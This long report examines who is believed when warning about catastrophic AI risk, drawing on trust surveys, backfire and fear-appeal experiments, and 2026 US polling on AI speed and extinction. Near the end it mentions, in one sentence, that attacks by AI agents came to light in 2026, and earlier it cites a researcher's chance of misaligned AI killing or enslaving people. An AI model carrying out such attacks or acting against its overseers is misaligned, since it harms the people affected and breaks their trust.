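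Surveys find that scientists are among the more trusted sources on AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, compared with 36% for Congress, and that 34% did not trust AI company chief executives at all. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked more directly whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety. University AI researchers were among the most trusted sources, along with international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists, while one in five people trusted nobody.

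Anyone who dismisses these results because of who published them has to explain why the results agree. Bryson Gillette did its survey for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter. The Washington AI Network released its poll on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon.

University researchers also have the advantage that both sides trust them. In Bryson Gillette's survey, they were the most trusted group among people who wanted advanced AI delayed or banned, and among the most trusted by the 17% who were content for expert-level AI to go ahead much as it is. But better messengers won't easily reach people who trust nobody on AI safety, who made up 30% of those very concerned about AI's long-term impact and 35% of those who had never used AI.

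Frequent AI users probably resemble the technical audience more than the average citizen does, and they are more inclined to trust AI companies. In the Washington AI Network poll, the general public trusted their member of Congress's judgment on AI regulation over that of an AI company's chief executive by 34% to 26%. People who used AI several times a day preferred the chief executive by 44% to 34%. An executive's warning might therefore persuade engineers more than it persuades the general public.

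Direct evidence on researchers is old. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at top machine-learning conferences. They had high trust in scientific and international organizations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries. Like the Washington AI Network poll, the survey measured whom people would trust with decisions. A researcher could believe a company's account of what its model did in testing without wanting the company to write the law.

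### Company leaders

Critics suspect that executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment or to obtain rules that suit them. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) sets out the investment argument, which is that describing AI as immensely powerful, even dangerous, supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely. The article quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who said the warnings were partly fundraising, partly a way for the companies to justify their existence, and probably a little ego.

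When executives warn that their own product may be dangerous, they appear to be speaking against their own interest, which ought to make the warning persuasive. How listeners hear it depends on whether they think it is aimed at consumers or investors. The warning would discourage consumers from buying the product, but investors can hear it as a claim to own the most important technology in the world.

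The warnings seem to hurt the AI industry. Axios cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively, and reports that several chief executives privately feared a movement to ban AI. Paul Keary, who runs a consultancy that advises executives, pointed out that the warnings may be honest and could lead voters to demand regulation. Some of the executives also believed AI was dangerous before they had a product to sell. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

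The suspicion about rules has more support. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models, and a licensing system costs a large company proportionally less than a small one. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* reports that official documents about AI from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention societal collapse, but that in September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and almost at once praised voluntary rules that large American companies had designed. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. AlgorithmWatch doubts that executives planned this in a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely noticed that the message worked.

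The order of events suggests that talk of extinction weakened the law, but it can't prove it. Governments had other reasons to regulate AI companies lightly, including fear of falling behind the United States and China. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 also contains duties for the most capable general-purpose models that were not in the 2021 draft.

Executives usually make two claims together that are better judged separately. Dario Amodei says that advanced AI is dangerous and that the responsible course is to build it with strong safeguards before less careful competitors do. His company had an obvious interest in the second claim when it raised $30 billion in February 2026, so that claim deserves heavy skepticism. Moderate skepticism is enough for the claim about danger, since making it has drawbacks for him and people with nothing to gain agree with it.

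### Employees and people who resign

People inside the companies know about unreleased models and internal arguments, and they often face consequences for speaking out. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the letter's central complaint that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The Drum's *AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak up* (2024) reports that Stuart Russell, who endorsed the letter along with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, called it brave and effective, "particularly as it's coming from the inside".

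The usual objection to such letters is that they are vague. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organizers, said OpenAI was racing recklessly to build AGI. In the newspaper article that introduced the group, his only specific complaint concerned Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Some employees thought Microsoft had added an updated GPT-4 to it before testing the model properly, which Microsoft denied.

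This objection is partly fair. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and the signatories noted that the law mainly protects whistleblowers who report illegal acts, while few laws apply to the AI industry. People in that position can't publish much detail, but outsiders still can't check a claim without it. Kokotajlo later put his views in a form that readers could test when he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast with dated predictions.

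In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies made the same worry public on a much larger scale. By then, the complaint about missing evidence had lost some of its force because companies had disclosed incidents that outsiders could examine.

A different discount still applies, because the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* may not have formed their views independently. Employees of a few companies share offices, internal message boards and friends, and many of them read the same essays before they were hired. Agreement among a thousand people is strong evidence if each of them examined the question separately, but much weaker if they mostly learned the conclusion from one another. The 1,171 signatories presumably fall somewhere in between, so a listener should count them as many fewer than 1,171 independent witnesses but many more than one.

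### Academics

Hinton and Bengio come closest to the kind of messenger the experiments suggest would work. Both are highly expert and spent decades on the technology they now warn about, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Critics tend to say that they know neural networks but not the rest of the world, and Gary Marcus and Philip Ball made the same objection to the insiders.

That objection is fair for the last steps of the argument, and forecasting is another weak point. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was completely obvious that AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Hospitals went on hiring radiologists. He was wrong about how quickly a capable technology would replace people in a complicated institution, and several of the premises that superforecasters doubt depend on similar predictions. This is a reason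 to discount his dates, but not what he says about how networks learn.

Bengio's funding is a weaker reason to doubt his warnings. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI, with grants from donors who also support other work on AI risk. He now has an institution that depends on people taking that risk seriously. But he began warning about it in 2023, so the grants can't have caused his change of mind.

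Prestige can't settle the dispute either. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has the same expertise, so listeners who want to defer to a founder of modern AI can choose the one they already agree with. For most of the dispute LeCun was also chief AI scientist at Meta, which wanted to keep releasing its models openly, so people who discount Amodei's warnings for self-interest should have discounted LeCun's reassurances similarly.

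ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes a study by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025. Respondents viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was producing dangerous unintended consequences. People who distrust AI scientists for this reason can easily believe their warnings, which match what they already fear.

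### Advocates, effective altruists and rationalists

Campaigners and researchers linked to effective altruism or the rationalist movement face the harshest attacks. Critics call them a cult or accuse them of making money from the fear they spread. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. This spending produced trained people who took jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls the result the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

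Some of this discount is justified. If a think-tank report, a university center and a government adviser all issue the same warning, and the same few donors helped start the careers of the people behind all three, a reader shouldn't count them as three independent sources. But the funding doesn't show that anyone is insincere. Donors usually fund people who already agree with them, and somebody who wanted to get rich from AI had better options in 2015 than a job at a nonprofit. Some donors also have financial interests in AI development. Jaan Tallinn, one of the most important funders of work on AI risk, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

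Advocates have recently begun to pay better-liked messengers to deliver their warnings. The campaign group ControlAI got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science program SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. Each reached about 200 times as many viewers as the group's own channel, and those viewers already trusted the presenter. But a presenter's endorsement is weaker evidence when it is paid for, and a viewer who learns of the payment later may trust neither the presenter nor the group. Creators can reduce that problem by naming the sponsor at the start and keeping control of the script.

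Other critics accept that advocates are sincere but find their behavior odd. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) complains that safety researchers discuss human extinction in the tone of a fun fact, or bury it in dry qualifications. One of his examples is a post in which the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a chance of maybe 20% that within a year misaligned AI would have killed or enslaved people or otherwise ended normal life. Wennerberg writes that he would be out of his mind if he believed anything similar. He contrasts these researchers with the activists of Stop AI, whom people may call mad but whose sincerity nobody doubts. Some of them chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters.

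The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2009 that people come to believe others partly by watching for acts that would be foolish if the speaker didn't mean what they said. Moving into a homeless shelter to campaign against AI is such an act, and so is giving up shares. A careful post about a 20% chance of disaster is weaker evidence of sincerity because writing it requires almost no sacrifice.

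Still, Wennerberg's standard is hard to meet. An oncologist who screamed while giving a diagnosis would not be more credible than a calm one, and researchers who lost their composure would quickly alienate the technical audience, which treats emotion as a sign of weak evidence. Engineers and the general public may want opposite things from the same speaker. His complaint is stronger when it concerns what people do. Readers can reasonably ask why someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% works at an AI company. Many of these people have an answer, but they rarely include it with the probability.

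Wennerberg also suspects that some doomsayers enjoy the drama and would find an ordinary future a little disappointing. He bases this on the AI Futures Project's scenarios, in which the preferred ending has people throwing a champagne party as they wait for superintelligence, while not building it gets a few short paragraphs. His guess about their feelings has no bearing on whether the forecast is right, but it might explain why some readers don't want these people in charge of the response.

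### The argument over AI Impacts' funding

Critics judged the AI Impacts survey by its backers. When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which both support work on existential risk. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruism, said more and more people were reconsidering whether the movement should set the agenda for AI, and predicted a backlash.

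Suspicion of funders is well founded in other fields. In a Cochrane review of drug and device studies, those paid for by manufacturers had favorable conclusions about a third more often than the rest. A funder rarely needs to falsify anything to get a favorable result, because choosing the question and the comparison can be enough. So the funding is a good reason to examine the AI Impacts questionnaire closely, as its critics did.

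Thomas Dietterich objected that many questions were written from a "doomer" perspective and that some had respondents assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher believes. That assumption weakens the questions about whether such machines would turn out well or badly, but it doesn't affect the 5% figure, because the extinction question was about future AI advances in general. Tim van Erven's complaint that the extinction question didn't specify a mechanism does apply to that figure.

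Margaret Mitchell noted that the AI Impacts survey had left out the two main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might have given lower numbers or refused to answer the question. She ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually answer requests for work from strangers, and she suspected that the people who did reply were more junior.

Katja Grace, who leads the research at AI Impacts, replied that existential risk shouldn't be the only subject of surveys, but that at least one should ask about it. She doubted she could do much about the charge of being an effective altruist, short of denouncing the movement. She said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to destroy humanity. She also described opinion inside AI Impacts as "more all over the place than people think", though she added that she didn't know what all her colleagues believed. Her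 team had tried to answer earlier complaints about sample size by inviting more people from more conferences.

Grace and colleagues reported that most respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad. They also published their own test in which rewording the extinction question doubled the median answer. Researchers who wanted only to alarm people would have had little reason to show how much their most famous number depends on wording. The funding probably did influence which surveys existed. For years no group with a different outlook asked thousands of AI researchers about these risks, and when O'Donovan and colleagues did, they used an open question and got a much less alarming result.

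Both teams made choices that suited their expectations, and neither had to cheat. In a better test, a team without ties to effective altruism would send the same kinds of researchers both the extinction question and a version written by Dietterich. If both medians were near 5%, the funding would no longer be a good reason to dismiss the number.

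## Do alarming messages backfire?

People who see engineers respond angrily to warnings about AI often conclude that the warnings do more harm than good. Warnings could do harm in two ways. An argument against people's views might strengthen those views, which is called the backfire effect. Fear might also make a warning fail where a calm one would have persuaded people. Researchers have tested both ideas many times, but almost always on members of the public.

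### The experiment that made backfire famous

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) describes a fall 2005 experiment with 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read a news story in which President George W. Bush defended the war in Iraq. Some versions added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. The students then rated how much they agreed that Iraq had such weapons right up to the invasion but hid or destroyed them just before U.S. forces arrived.

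Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the story without the correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who also read the correction. Among everyone else, the correction lowered agreement from 22% to 13%. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who argue hard against an unwelcome fact may end up with more reasons for their old view than they started with.

The doubling depended on the answers of about four or five people, because only 33 of the students were conservatives. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a simpler version the next spring, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. By then the Bush administration had stopped relying on the weapons to justify the war, which may have made the correction easier to accept. Only two of their five experiments produced a backfire.

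Many readers remembered those two experiments and forgot the other three. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021), who co-wrote the original study, complains that people took it to show that all corrections are counterproductive, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs last. He says the experiments support neither claim, and that later research suggests the effect is "extremely rare in practice".

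### What larger experiments found

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarized subjects, where backfire should be most likely, but no correction caused it. Loyalty still affected how people responded. In an interview with Poynter (2016), they said that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side.

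Corrections deal with facts that somebody can look up, whereas warnings about AI are mostly forecasts and arguments about policy. The three experiments by Guess and Coppock come closer, because they measured opinions on disputed policies:

- **Gun control.** About ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando in 2016, 2,122 Americans saw invented research showing that gun laws either reduce or increase gun deaths, or saw nothing. Most opinions hardly moved. The clearest change was among supporters of stricter laws, whose support fell from 93% to about 85% when the evidence went against them.
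- **The minimum wage.** Nearly 1,200 people watched videos arguing for or against a higher minimum wage. Compared with people who saw one video from each side, those who had wanted a low minimum raised their preferred figure by about 60 cents an hour after two videos in favor. Those who had wanted a high one lowered theirs by about $1.70 after two videos against.
- **The death penalty.** Nearly 700 people read two research summaries on whether executions deter crime. Supporters and opponents both ended up about one point apart on a seven-point scale, depending on whether both summaries said yes or both said no.

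Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the information, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Guess and Coppock also checked whether the messages made opinions more spread out, as they should if some people were moving against the information. The gun and death-penalty messages generally did not. One combination of minimum-wage videos did, but this could also mean that some people moved further than others in the same direction.

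The death-penalty experiment is a redesign of a famous one from 1979, in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed the same mixed evidence to students who supported the death penalty and students who opposed it. Both groups reported that their views had become more extreme, but people aren't very accurate at describing how their own views have changed. An engineer's post saying that the latest warning made them *less* worried about AI has the same weakness as evidence.

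Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues from many persuasion experiments that opposing groups usually move in the same direction by similar, small amounts. One experiment used an article by Senator Rand Paul that called for a flat tax and described the tax agency as "rogue". Coppock tested it on 860 people online and 518 policy professionals, such as political staff, journalists and lawyers. On a seven-point scale, support for a flat tax rose by 1.13 points among Republicans online and 0.54 among Democrats online. For the professionals, the increases were 0.52 for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats, though the Democrats' increase could be due to chance.

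The policy professionals are the closest group in this research to a technical audience, and they also argue for a living. Their views shifted about half as much as those of the online sample, but in the same direction. If skill at counter-arguing caused backfire, it should have appeared in this group.

The typical effect in Coppock's experiments is around five percentage points, and one third to one half of it remains after ten days. Nyhan describes similar fading after Barack Obama released his birth certificate in April 2011. More Americans then believed that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had fallen back to where it started.

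When groups' views move in parallel, their original disagreement also remains almost intact. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), the political scientist Diana Mutz asks how groups that always move together could ever reach a consensus. The Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration on AI narrowed the gap only slightly.

### Where a warning could still push people away

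Coppock leaves out messages that tell people which groups hold which position. These can push people in opposite directions, as when learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill raises support for it among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats, which is the usual result. Two of Coppock's critics, Eunji Kim and John Sides, doubt that many real political messages come without such cues. Sides adds that people in experiments have to read things they would normally skip.

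Both objections apply to warnings about AI. A reader on social media often learns that the writer is an effective altruist or a "doomer" before reaching the argument, and can stop reading at that point. If the warning then makes the reader more skeptical, the reader may be reacting to the writer's group. Guess and Coppock also concede that evidence might drive people apart in settings where opposing sides routinely insult each other, and they did not test such settings.

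### Why angry replies are a poor guide

Coppock thinks theories of backfire confuse how people feel about a message with its effect on their opinions. In his experiments, people shifted toward messages they disliked as well as ones they liked. For example, an engineer who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might read a warning that it is 10% and double their estimate to 2%. They could still think the warning is wrong by a factor of five and post a furious, sincere reply calling the writer a fraud.

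People also choose whether to reply, so angry replies may not represent readers as a whole. If one in 10,000 of the 169 million views of Jacob Coxon's resignation thread led to an angry reply, there would be about 17,000 of them, far more than most people would read. Nyhan makes a similar point about American politics, where a small, intensely interested minority consumes a lot of misinformation and may be especially visible in conversation. Nobody appears to have compared the beliefs of people who reply angrily to AI warnings with those of people who read them and say nothing.

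Angry replies to a warning can still do damage because bystanders read them too. If most people move slightly toward whatever argument they see, they will also move slightly toward an argument made in a good joke about doomers. So even if the warning itself makes no reader less concerned, it could reduce concern overall by provoking replies that are more persuasive or reach more people. The sender could also lose a job offer or a collaborator even if everyone's beliefs move slightly closer to the sender's.

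### How fear appeals are supposed to work

A fear appeal tells people that something terrible will happen unless they do what the speaker recommends. The standard theory is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. (The two parallel processes are controlling the danger and controlling the fear. They have nothing to do with Coppock's parallel groups.) As *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains, the outcome depends on how people judge both the threat and their ability to do something about it. Step by step:

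1. Listeners judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they lose interest.
2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. Psychologists call these beliefs response efficacy and self-efficacy.
3. If both answers are yes, they try to control the danger. A smoker who thinks quitting would help, and that they could manage it, makes a plan to quit.
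4. If either answer is no, they try to control the fear instead. They avoid the subject, play down the threat or reject the message.

People who reject an alarming message can also attack the speaker. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes three defensive reactions to frightening messages that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953. Some people stop paying attention, some become aggressive toward the communicator, and some forget the message or minimize the danger. The aggressive reaction looks a lot like the backlash against AI warnings.

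In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of more than a hundred papers on fear appeals. On average, frightening messages modestly shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior in the direction the speaker wanted. Messages worked better when they also told people what to do, but those without such advice still tended to help, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. This supports the part of Witte's model that says efficacy helps, but gives much less support to the idea that frightened people without a remedy turn against the message.

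*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long-running dispute over whether fear appeals work, in which Gerjo Kok and colleagues argue that they do so only in very rare cases. One reason for the disagreement is that experiments usually measure what people think or intend, and seldom what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behavior, and it found that adding fear to a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

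This limitation matters less for AI than for smoking. People who warn about extinction mostly want listeners to take the risk seriously and support a policy, and fear appeals have been most effective at changing attitudes.

### The climate study people cite

People who think doom-laden messages backfire often cite *Apocalypse Soon?*, a 2011 paper on global warming by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. Feinberg and Willer propose that dire predictions threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that people protect this belief by doubting the predictions.

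In one experiment, 97 Berkeley undergraduates read about dire consequences of global warming, either with or without possible solutions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. In a second experiment by the same researchers, 45 participants unscrambled sentences and then watched a frightening video about warming, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. For half of them, the sentences described the world as just, and this half was more skeptical about warming afterward.

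The finding that dire messages backfire was narrower than its reputation. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) summarize it as an effect on people who strongly believe in a just world. Dire messages without a solution made these people more skeptical of climate change, and dire messages with a solution made them less skeptical. People with a weak belief in a just world didn't show this pattern.

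The evidence is also thin, since the two experiments had 142 participants in total. The researchers on the 2021 project, including Feinberg and Willer themselves, described the original studies as too small to detect such effects reliably and proposed replications with 6,860 people. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, also tried to reproduce the effects of three highly cited climate messaging strategies in five studies with 3,216 people and found only limited evidence that they persuade. They then tested the ten most cited on 13,544 Americans, and six had statistically significant effects.

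So the 2011 paper is a weak reason to avoid dire language. Its advice to include a solution is sounder, because research on fear appeals independently supports it.

### Extinction as a fear appeal

The claim that AI could kill everyone describes the largest possible threat, and one that includes the listener. Speakers often make it without saying what the listener can do. A smoker can quit, but a web developer who hears that AI companies may end the world within ten years has no obvious equivalent. If the developer believes the warning, Witte's model predicts fear control, such as joking, changing the subject or attacking the speaker's motives.

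Some warnings do suggest an action people can take. Common Dreams reports that William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, told voters that AI development needs a pause and that only the federal government has the power to intervene. People can act on that by voting. Researchers at AI companies can do more than most people. They can work on alignment, sign a statement, press their managers or resign, though resigning is a major sacrifice.

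A remedy only helps if the listener thinks it would work. Many researchers doubt that a pause would, so telling them to support one does little to help. It may also annoy them by provoking reactance. A warning that offers several credible actions should avoid more of these problems than one that insists on a pause.

The model also doesn't fit the most common kind of skeptic well. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at a hundredth of a percent isn't frightened, so has no fear to control, and the model predicts that they will lose interest rather than become hostile. Fear could explain hostility in people who half believe the warning, but, as with reactance, hostility alone doesn't show that fear is the cause.

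None of the fear-appeal or backfire experiments described here tested AI researchers. The health messages also warned of dangers that doctors agree on, and readers had little reason to doubt them. Warnings of catastrophic AI risk are contested forecasts, and engineers may question the competence of the people making them. Fear probably adds less to a message when the audience mainly doubts that the danger exists.

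### Putting a number on it

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade, though he said the risk from present models was low. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also gave a chance of at least 10%, without a timeframe, and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

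Numbers express probability more precisely than words do. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When their colleague Sherman Kent asked what they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. "AI could kill everyone" is even vaguer, since it would be true even if the chance were one in a billion.

The figure is also more alarming than it sounds. A typical 35-year-old American has roughly a 2% or 3% chance of dying within ten years from all causes. If Hubinger is right, AI is several times more likely to kill that person over the decade than everything else put together. Some listeners who make this comparison will be terrified, and others will decide that the number must be wrong. The probability should shock AI researchers less, since many of them gave similar figures to AI Impacts in 2023, but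 the ten-year deadline would probably shock them.

Engineers expect a number to come from a measurement or a model, but estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe come from judgment. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that adding a numerical range to a statistic, such as an unemployment figure, reduced the public's trust only slightly, so admitting uncertainty seems to do little harm to a speaker's credibility. But their statistics came from data, and there is no sample of past human extinctions from which to estimate the risk.

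*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) addresses this problem openly. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who has also worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, believes there is about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, though he doesn't claim precision. He argues that several basic debates about AI remain unresolved and that people will have to act before they are settled. He recommends a pause in AI development.

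Irving's candor about precision helps, but a skeptic can object that an unresolved debate doesn't imply a 50% probability. Someone undecided about each of Carlsmith's six premises ends up far below 50%. To get from uncertainty to 50%, a speaker has to argue that catastrophe happens by default unless several things go right. Irving does offer reasons for his figure, and a technical reader will judge it by those.

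Geoffrey Hinton supported Hubinger's remark, and Zeteo's editors mocked it. Politicians also used the warnings. Senator Bernie Sanders cited them as proof that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. Lawrence argued that "even a 5% chance" was too great a risk, but he was talking about a released bioweapon, authoritarian rule or an AI hacker crashing the economy, not human extinction.

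These reactions come from people who chose to speak, so they can't show whether the number changed anyone's estimate. A Data for Progress poll that Common Dreams reported alongside the warnings can't show this either, because it asked about a bill and came out the day after Coxon resigned. It found that 68% of likely voters supported the bill, by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, to pause advanced AI. No study seems to have measured how Hubinger's or Irving's figure affected readers' beliefs, whether or not those readers were technical.

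Stating a probability can also shift listeners in different directions, depending on their own estimates. If people move toward the figure they hear, "more than 10%" should raise the estimate of someone at 1% and might lower that of someone at 40%. Survival also won't settle who was right. If everyone is still alive in 2036, that will be only weak evidence against Hubinger, because a 10% risk still leaves a 90% chance of survival. A skeptic who put the risk at zero would have given survival a 100% chance, so the evidence would favor the skeptic by only 10 to 9.

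## Is the public dividing along party lines?

The American public was already uneasy about AI before the warnings of September 2026. Most Democrats and, in most polls, most Republicans think the technology is moving too fast, but the parties are no longer equally worried. This matters to researchers and engineers because, if concern about AI becomes one party's position, people may assume that anyone who shares it is taking a political side.

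### How fast is too fast?

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% not fast enough (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A week earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared these two polls with three others from the same year.

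| Poll, 2026 | Question | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is the *use* of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | Slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should US companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | Slow down or stop | 77% | Not published | Not published |
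| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | Too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | Too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The results range from 55% to 77%, and the polls with the lowest and highest results were taken about a week apart. The most likely reason for the gap is the wording. Quinnipiac's options included a reason to stop (safety) and a point at which work could resume. CBS's options included neither, and 12% chose to stop, compared with 30% in the Quinnipiac poll.

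CBS is also the only one of the four pollsters with party figures to find fewer than half of Republicans on the worried side. It asked what companies should do, while the others asked whether AI is moving too fast. A Republican could think AI is moving too fast and still not want American companies to slow down, for example because of China. Mentioning China doesn't always turn voters against slowing down, though. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

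### An advocacy group's poll

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for rules on advanced AI, got some of the highest numbers. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June and found that 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems and 82% thought companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it.

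These were statements to agree or disagree with, and none mentioned a downside. People tend to agree with statements that sound sensible, and few would oppose an off switch. Another item combined two claims, that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. Someone who agreed with only one of them had no way to show it.

The institute's other questions made people choose between two policies, and the results depended heavily on the alternative. People preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but support for the ban fell to 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. A campaigner could truthfully report either figure, but the institute published both, along with the full wording of the questions.

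The sample also calls for caution because the institute used online panels that people choose to join. It found that concern rose steeply with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and older. AP-NORC, which recruits its panel by random sampling, found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The two polls asked different questions, so sampling may not explain the conflicting results, but opt-in panels are known to attract careless answers, particularly from people who say they are young.

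The institute called partisan differences "negligible", with 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanting the off switch. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a survey that began five days later and ran until mid-July, reports a 22-point partisan gap on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. Both findings can be right, because the off-switch question is about a safeguard, while answers to Annenberg's question can also reflect opinions of a Republican administration.

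### Speed, jobs, control and extinction

People who say AI is moving too fast may have very different worries in mind. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worries most about self-driving trucks taking his job. In a CBS News (2026) poll in May, 78% thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers. In a YouGov (2026) poll that month, 51% were very or somewhat worried about AI replacing jobs that they or their families depend on.

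The party gap depends on the subject. In the Annenberg survey of June and July, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to harm employment. The gap was 21 points on the environment (58% and 37%) but only 9 points on privacy and on children's safety. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. Fox News (2026) found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. AI seems to divide the parties most on subjects that already divided them. These would include an international treaty to pause AI but, so far, not keeping AI under control at home.

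Answers about extinction vary more than answers about anything else. At the high end, 73% told Quinnipiac in September that they were concerned about human survival. In late May and early June, YouGov (2026) asked about Yudkowsky's main claim without naming him. Only 22% agreed that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50% disagreed. The AI agents' attacks came to light between the two polls and probably account for some of the 51-point difference. But most of it could be due to wording, because a person can reasonably worry that something could happen and still reject the claim that it will.

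People who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't necessarily treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in the same weeks as YouGov's. In that poll, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two.

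Some respondents may not have meant it, since agreeing with a pollster commits them to nothing. Others may feel helpless. Theusch mentioned the Terminator films and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Either way, most people probably don't hold firm opinions about extinction, so party leaders could change them.

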